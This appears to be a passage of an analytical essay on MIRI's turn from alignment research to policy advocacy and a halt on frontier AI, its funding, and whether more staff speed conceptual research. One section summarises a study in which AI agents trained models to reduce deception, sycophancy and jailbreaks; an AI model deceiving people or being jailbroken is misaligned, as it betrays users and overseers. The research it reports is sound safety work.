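MIRI said it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that communicating with the public and politicians could achieve something.

MIRI had lost hope in technical solutions partly because alignment research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", as it wrote in an update at the end of 2024. There also seemed to be less time left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models that OpenAI used in its chatbot ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than expected, and those staff now found it more plausible that people could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

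The possibility that companies could reach AGI by scaling up existing methods was especially bad for the kind of research MIRI had done, because those companies would not need to wait for new foundations. If AGI required several new ideas, people looking for safer foundations would have some chance of finding theirs first.

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one researcher had answered 52, and most gave less than ten. Expectations had clearly moved earlier since 2017, though the staff had published no numbers then and the team had since changed. In *The Problem* (2024), a statement of its position, MIRI wrote that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

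MIRI's evidence about the public came almost entirely from 2023. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At the Senate meeting Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that at the beginning of the year, MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

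These events showed that people were paying attention, but none committed a government to anything. Bourgon thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. He also thought early work could help later if a serious but survivable accident alarmed politicians.

### How much the failed research contributed

The new strategy came more than two years after the December 2020 verdict, so the failure can't have been its immediate cause. MIRI first looked for other plans, and until shortly before the change it still had much more hope for technical solutions than for an international agreement.

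MIRI's choice between research and policy depended on how their chances of success compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2017 MIRI gave technical research a 5 per cent chance of averting disaster and a policy campaign 1 per cent. If only its estimate for research had changed, falling to 2 per cent, MIRI would have kept looking for better research, which is roughly what it did in 2021 and 2022. If only its estimate for policy had changed, rising to 3 per cent, MIRI would have welcomed the public's interest and carried on with its research. Policy has the better chance only if both estimates change. On this reading, MIRI needed to lose hope in research before the events of 2023 could change its priorities, and the failed project was one of several reasons it lost that hope.

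The failure probably affected MIRI more than it would have affected another organisation. One unsuccessful project is weak evidence about alignment research as a whole, and a group that admired other approaches could have joined one of them. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most of the alternatives, so when they stopped believing in their own approach, they saw few others worth pursuing.

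The end of the project also made the change easier, because it left MIRI with a smaller research programme to protect. Large donations from 2020 and 2021 covered MIRI's costs while it decided what to do. One reader of the strategy update wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and public outreach. MIRI largely avoided that problem by recruiting and training other people, which took much of 2024.

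MIRI has dated the change in two ways. On the history page of its website, it writes that its leaders began "a major pivot to chasing what scraps of hope remained" in 2020. In its 2024 update, it wrote that it reduced its research in late 2020 and 2021 and began moving to communications and governance in 2023. The 2024 account is more informative, because the history page makes two years of searching sound like part of a single change.

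### Thiergart's dissent

Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the overall choice in a footnote to his announcement. She accepted that MIRI could contribute in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for empirical work.

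Thiergart wanted MIRI to do more technical work that could support regulation, above all on how regulators could use measurements to set scientifically sound safety standards. MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations could help it supply theoretical frameworks. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments about the risk. Providing these arguments, ideally based on experiments, mattered more to her than presenting philosophical arguments to the public. She was more hopeful about influencing companies and building a scientific consensus than about achieving substantial regulatory success in the next one to three years.

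Bourgon's reasons are a fairly strong reply. Research skill is of limited use if the research will not be ready in time, and MIRI had just spent several years on engineering-heavy research that its leaders judged a failure, while its public outreach had gone better than it expected. MIRI also wanted companies to stop building more powerful systems, whereas standards do most good if companies continue to build them under supervision.

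Thiergart's short-term forecast has held up reasonably well. Nearly three years later, governments had not agreed to a halt. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying in April 2026 that there had been no serious discussion of the threat in the Senate. The forecast's accuracy does not show that her alternative would have achieved more.

Some readers objected that MIRI was giving up on alignment research too soon. In the comments on MIRI's strategy update, one reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to the problem, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress can seem impossible while everyone shares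 the same mistake, and then come suddenly. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is likely within any particular number of years.

Wei Dai had argued since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, but he now thought it was probably overconfident about how hard alignment was. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause, but he objected to how MIRI argued for one. He warned that if alignment research appeared to make progress over the next few years, MIRI could lose its credibility and harm everyone else who had called for a pause. A MIRI employee replied that people should think less of MIRI if it made bad predictions, and that MIRI preferred to give its real reasons.

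### The Technical Governance Team

MIRI started its Technical Governance Team in 2024 to work out how a halt could function. Its researchers first asked whether anyone could monitor the computing power companies use to develop frontier AI. An agreement to stop large training runs is hard to enforce if a government can run one in secret. The team therefore studies how to locate AI chips and determine what their owners use them for, including through tamper-resistant technology that would verify a chip's use.

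In a 2025 research agenda, the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI systems on course to surpass people. It concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI had adopted a halt as its goal two years earlier, so the agenda explains MIRI's position more fully but isn't independent support for it. The team followed with a draft international agreement in November 2025 and prepared six more papers for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

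Its members also advise governments directly. They took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, and one of them, Aaron Scher, accepted an invitation to speak to the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. In late 2025, MIRI said the team was only beginning to move from broad questions to specific measures that legislators could use.

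The team does technical research in support of regulation, as Thiergart had proposed, but it mainly studies how to stop AI development, whereas she had emphasised how to measure and regulate it.

Alignment research has become a small part of MIRI's work. In December 2025, MIRI described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, and said it still supported "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. It did not mention the Agent Foundations team, though agent foundations had been MIRI's main focus for several years starting in 2013.

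### The book and the public campaign

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The "It" in the title is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part gives the basic argument that AI is dangerous, the second tells a fictional story of how disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do.

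The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Journalists' reactions were often polarised. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned, and accepted the loss because it wanted to raise an alarm rather than make money.

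In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It also covers jobs, privacy and robots, because MIRI hopes readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to listen to its view of the long-term danger.

People outside MIRI brought its concerns more attention that autumn. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post received more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the probability of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported that Yudkowsky wished people a happy "Coxon Day". MIRI had spent years trying to attract this kind of attention, but it would be hard to establish how much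 its own campaign had made people receptive to the warning.

Soares went further than Hubinger the following month. He put the probability of extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He wanted governments to stop training of general-purpose AI but thought researchers should continue with specialised uses, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. By early November, MIRI had also published a policy post by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

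### Paying for the new strategy

MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. At the end of 2024, it expected to have $16 million in reserve and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. In December 2025, MIRI put that year's spending at about $7.1 million, close to its 2020 peak, and expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve. It wants to hold enough for two years of spending, and its central estimate of spending for 2026 was $8 million, so it set out to raise the remaining $6 million.

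MIRI did not know whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a public campaign. In its 2025 fundraiser, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, for a total of $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) still described this as the organisation's largest fundraiser ever. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money from individuals, so much of MIRI's earlier support continued after the change.

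By June 2026, MIRI had announced two further gifts that mattered much more: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. Moskovitz's gift was about 61 per cent of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the fundraiser and these two donors. MIRI had changed its strategy, but it still depended heavily on a few large funders, as it had in 2020.

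### From secrecy to publicity

MIRI is now far more open than it was under its 2018 nondisclosed-by-default policy. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that candid communication was generally a good default. He also planned to expand the research team, partly so that it could explain its results better.

MIRI's treatment of AGI timelines shows the change most clearly. According to Jessica Taylor, MIRI discouraged her from publishing a forecast in 2017, but in January 2024 it published the results of its own staff poll. By then, ChatGPT had shown investors and programmers what AI could do, so another forecast was unlikely to draw many more people into the race to develop AGI.

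Much of the difference in secrecy comes from the kind of work involved. An algorithm to replace gradient descent might help someone build a more powerful system, whereas a draft treaty on monitoring chips probably would not. Other people also have to read a treaty for it to have any effect. MIRI may therefore still accept its old arguments for secrecy. Bourgon did not mention the 2018 policy when he announced the new strategy, and the change in direction did not lead MIRI to publish the technical results of the 2017 research.

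MIRI now tells donors more about what their money pays for. Its 2026 budget projected about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. At the end of 2024, a reader complained that MIRI's yearly update contained barely any details of what it had done. A member of the communications team agreed, explained that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and said donors could reasonably wait for a proper fundraising appeal.

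Anyone can read the book and the draft agreement, but the results are still hard to judge because nobody can easily tell whether either has made a halt more likely. During the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee admitted that past work did little to help outsiders evaluate the next projects, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. MIRI planned to hire someone to measure which of its arguments and methods were working.

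## Does adding people speed up conceptual research?

When MIRI announced its new research directions in 2018, Nate Soares expected deconfusion to be serial and to come from small communities, but he also thought MIRI's new work would go faster with more staff. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a few people have to do the work in a fixed order, it is unclear how ten more would help.

Both claims can be true if engineers speed up the tests while a few senior researchers decide what to test. Suppose a researcher has an idea about optimization and a team of engineers needs six weeks to build a program to test it. Twice as many engineers might finish in three or four weeks. But if the program then fails and the researcher needs another six weeks to understand why, the extra engineers can do little to shorten that. The value of hiring them therefore depended on how much of MIRI's time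 was spent waiting for code rather than for ideas.

MIRI published no figures on this. In December 2019, MIRI wrote that it was still looking for the bottlenecks in its research.

Soares's examples from the history of science suggest that adding researchers helps most in the later stages of a field. Archimedes did useful work in both branches of calculus long before anyone turned his intuitions into something simple enough to teach. Soares thought fields like this began to build "properly and quickly" only after someone had formalised the ideas and many researchers could share them accurately. MIRI was hiring while it was still looking for the concepts. It could justify this only if it was already close to finding them, as its staff believed in 2018.

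### Work that has to happen in order

Soares developed the serial argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering people who defended research that speeds up AI because they thought it helped alignment even more. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, and adding people doesn't make them faster. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

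Soares thought researchers could easily divide up the work of observing how existing AI systems behave, but that theoretical work was more serial. A later online discussion, *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, quotes his description of work that seems to need "some researcher retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The person who started the discussion accepted that the hardest parts of alignment were like this, and asked how researchers could still work on them in parallel.

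A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the most that extra people can achieve. If a share s of the work is serial and k times as many people do the rest, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

As an illustration, suppose that ten people would need ten years for a project and that half of the work is serial. Doubling the staff gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) ≈ 1.33,

so the project takes seven and a half years. It also uses 150 person-years of labour instead of 100, because half the team has nothing useful to do during the serial part. The result depends heavily on the serial share, as the following figures show.

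| Serial share of the work | Speed-up from doubling the staff | Speed-up from unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.82 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 1.33 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 1.05 | 1.11 |

These are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the extra people are as good as the first ones and cost nobody any time.

However, the formula also assumes that the serial part takes a fixed time, and finding a concept may depend more on luck. Suppose one researcher has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding an idea that everything else depends on. The average wait is ten years. If four researchers search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it in a given year is

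1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent,

and the average wait falls to just under three years. Under these assumptions, extra researchers help almost in proportion to their number, even though nobody can divide the discovery itself into pieces. But each of them must be capable of finding the idea. An engineer who implements other people's ideas improves the odds only indirectly, by showing sooner which ideas are wrong.

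### Researchers who do not "stack"

In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), Soares explained why he thought hiring more research leaders would not save much time. Researchers stack, in his sense, if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He had observed that new people with a promising vision of their own usually pursue it instead of speeding up somebody else's. For example, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not speed each other up, and Vanessa Kosoy's differed from both.

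Soares made an exception for one or two close collaborators who see a problem the same way, and mentioned Kosoy's work with Alexander Appel. He guessed that such partners and good practical support could make a leading researcher about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, but had failed. The private project may have been one of these attempts, since it drew on three senior people's ideas.

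His explanation was that there are a great many possible approaches, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Two people with such intuitions will rarely have the same one. In an extreme case where every approach would work but only after 30 years of study, the solution would arrive 30 years after the first researcher began, no matter how many others started later.

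This fits MIRI's 2019 statement that its more mathematical research tended to follow individual researchers' models and tastes, and that it did not expect those researchers to all share one view of the problem.

Soares looked at people whom others already recognised for having their own vision, so his evidence may leave out equally able people who joined an existing programme and made it much faster. The paper on learned optimizers is a possible counterexample, because four people contributed equally to one set of ideas. But it is a small example, and nobody knows how long one of them would have taken alone.

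Extra researchers can also be valuable without saving time. If ten people follow separate approaches that each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. This is a good reason to fund more alignment researchers, but it does not support MIRI's hiring plan, which mostly added engineers to approaches its leaders had already chosen. Soares's guess that good support can double a leader's speed is more relevant to that plan. If he was right, a few well-matched colleagues would provide most of the benefit, and MIRI could not expect the gains to keep growing with its staff.

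### Coordination

A larger team also has to spend more time keeping its members informed. Frederick Brooks, who managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train the new ones and there are more people to coordinate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

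Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs half an hour a week to keep up with each other's work. In a team of 10, each person spends 4.5 hours a week on these conversations and has 35.5 left. In a team of 20, each person spends 9.5 hours and has 30.5 left. Doubling the team therefore raises its total time left for other work from 355 to 610 hours a week, an increase of only 72 per cent.

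The senior researchers lose these hours too, which slows down the serial part. If half the work is serial, the time the project needs, as a fraction of the original, is

0.5 × (35.5/30.5) + 0.5 × (355/610) ≈ 0.87.

Doubling the staff now makes the project only about 15 per cent faster, compared with 33 per cent before. These numbers are invented, and half an hour per pair is probably too much for most software teams. Managers can also avoid much of this communication. If they divide 20 people into four groups of five and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 46 pairs, about the same as in an undivided team of 10.

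Dividing a team can save time, but it separates people who might have noticed that they were working on the same problem. In ordinary engineering, managers can often define the boundaries between groups in advance. MIRI's staff did not yet know which parts of their problem belonged together, and MIRI had few managers, so it was poorly placed to save time this way.

### What secrecy changes

Secrecy prevents conversations with outsiders without reducing the number a team needs internally. If 20 researchers could each talk to five well-informed critics elsewhere, secrecy would prevent up to 100 exchanges but leave all 190 internal pairs. The team would be as hard to coordinate as any large group, but would miss much of the criticism available to an open one. A ban on asking colleagues about their work, like the one Jessica Taylor described, would reduce internal conversations as well.

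New staff also take longer to train if they can't read about the research before they arrive. The people who know the private ideas best do much of that training, and the serial work depends on the same people.

Soares expected secrecy to speed up the research overall because people would think more freely. He could have been right even if these drawbacks were real. In the ten-year example, if freer thinking shortened the serial half from five years to four, the project would take nine years with no new staff. But that gain would disappear if the team spent an extra year on a mistake that outside critics would have caught. MIRI has released nothing that would show which effect was larger.

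Secrecy also makes it less useful for people outside the organisation to search in parallel. The calculation with four independent researchers assumed that when one succeeds, the other three learn the result immediately. If that researcher keeps the result private, the others gain nothing until it is released.

### Team size in published research

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019 that covered more than 65 million, according to Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019).

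They measured whether a paper replaced the work it built on or drew more attention to it. Let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

It ranges from −1, for work that purely develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that completely displaces them.

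Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular ideas, and other researchers took longer to notice their work.

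These differences could arise because large teams work on different subjects. The researchers therefore compared papers that the same author wrote in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for each paper's content. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained, so simple differences between people are unlikely to explain it. But the same person may join a large team for routine work and write alone when trying something strange.

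The general pattern seems to support Soares's view that deconfusion comes from small groups. MIRI could also have used it to defend a division of labour, since the researchers found that successful work by small teams often became the basis for work by large ones. James Evans, a co-author, recommended in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, because most will fail.

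Some of the study's details apply less well to MIRI. The pattern held in 90 per cent of disciplines, but engineering and computing were among the exceptions. Engineers and computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Small teams that acknowledged funding from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggested that this might be because reviewers are cautious or because teams have to follow the proposal that was funded.

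### The dispute over the disruption score

Other researchers doubt that the effect exists. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, criticised both the score and the result on team size. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, report that the link with team size largely disappeared when Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the numbers of references and citations. Huang and Xie then tried to show that the original result was mostly an artefact of larger teams' longer reference lists.

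For example, suppose a hundred later papers cite an article that has one reference. Thirty of them also cite the reference, and another hundred papers cite only the reference. The article's score is (70 − 30)/200 = 0.2. If the article had cited two more relevant papers, sixty of the hundred might also cite at least one of its references, and 300 other papers might cite only the references. The score would fall to (40 − 60)/400 = −0.05, although the article's findings would be the same.

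Huang and Xie tested this on about 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling. They also devised a new score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this score, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new score was also much better at distinguishing prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers. Huang and Xie did not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive, since larger teams may have better resources or different topics.

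Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original research, quickly replied with two colleagues. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, argued that the new score is biased in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 papers cite an article and only 100 cite one of its references. Even if all 100 also cite the article, the score for that reference is

(900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8.

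An obscure reference can therefore only make a famous paper look disruptive, and most papers have many obscure references. Lin and colleagues checked 107 Nobel-winning papers that counted as developing earlier work under the old score, and 106 of them counted as disruptive under the new one. One of the 106, a paper on an unusual state of matter called the Bose–Einstein condensate, extended a discovery that another group had made shortly before. Its score rose from −0.55 to 0.61.

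They also argued that identifying prize-winners is a poor test, because juries reward important developments as well as disruptive discoveries. This is a strong objection to one part of Huang and Xie's case. Finally, they compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce the most strongly developmental work.

That comparison supports half of the original claim, that large teams more often develop existing ideas. But a group can produce more developmental papers and also more disruptive ones. The two sides also disagree about whether the old score depends on the length of the reference list, although both used data from the same database. The average effect of team size on disruption remains uncertain, and its direction depends on the measure.

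The research would apply only loosely to MIRI even without this dispute. It counts authors per paper, whereas MIRI was expanding its staff, and an organisation can employ 20 people who write in pairs. More importantly, the data omit private projects that produce no papers and most public projects that fail before anyone writes them up.

### AI agents as extra researchers

By 2026, research groups could add labour without hiring anyone by giving tasks to AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. Two experiments from that year show which parts of research benefited.

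Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers already submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers who wrote the papers could judge the agents' answers as experts on the same questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and those researchers rejected both results.

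This is close to the division that would make Soares's two claims compatible, because the engineering progressed without resolving the open question. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and another system might do better. The agents also worked on the questions alone, whereas MIRI's engineers had senior researchers to guide them. The experiment shows that engineering ability was not enough for these agents, but it doesn't show how much they could have helped a good researcher.

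A month later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported much better results on a different kind of problem. It covered ten failures that researchers can already measure with public tests, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (getting past a model's safety rules). The agents proposed methods and data for further training to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

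The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so it is less likely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers at the start did not improve their results, and for deception the best automated method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

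Chen and colleagues' result complicates the division between engineering and ideas, because their agents chose methods as well as implementing them, and apparently chose well. The agents could try a proposal, see its score and try another, so extra labour was useful at every stage. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had an open-ended question and no such score to measure their progress.

MIRI's private research probably resembled the open-ended case more closely, since passing a type check did not show that an idea mattered. If so, MIRI needed a reliable way to tell which proposals were good more than it needed additional people to produce and test them. Finding one may require conceptual research. For example, somebody has to work out what deception means in an AI system before anyone can build a useful test for it.

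The limit in Amdahl's formula still applies when labour is cheap. If agents did all the parallel work instantly in the ten-year example, the serial half would still take five years. To shorten that time, agents would have to help people find concepts or find some themselves.

### How much one case can support

MIRI did not design its expansion as an experiment on team size. Between 2017 and 2020, it changed its research topic, hired a different kind of researcher, kept most results private and tried to manage a larger team. During the pandemic, it also changed where and how its staff worked. Any of these changes could have affected the outcome, and some could have affected each other.

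There was also no control group. A fair test would need a similar team that used the same theory with fewer engineers, or one that had the same engineers but published openly. MIRI's earlier research is a poor substitute because it addressed different problems, and MIRI's smaller public projects had different aims.

The timing further weakens the test. Most of the new staff joined in 2019, less than two years before MIRI scaled the project back. New staff need time to learn, especially in private research. If MIRI's leaders lost hope during 2020, the larger team may have worked at full strength for only about a year.

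Failure also doesn't show that the extra people were useless. If the theory was flawed, more engineers could not have made it succeed, but they might have helped MIRI discover the flaw in three years instead of six. An outsider who sees only the final result cannot tell whether the extra people sped up the work.

MIRI had a clear priority, capable engineers and more money than it had planned for, but three years later its leaders did not have the results they wanted. This is evidence against assuming that staff and money will be enough for a similar expansion to succeed. The most useful evidence on whether the extra staff sped up the research at all would be a record of how long MIRI's researchers waited for engineers to finish experiments, and how long the engineers then waited for someone to decide what to try next.
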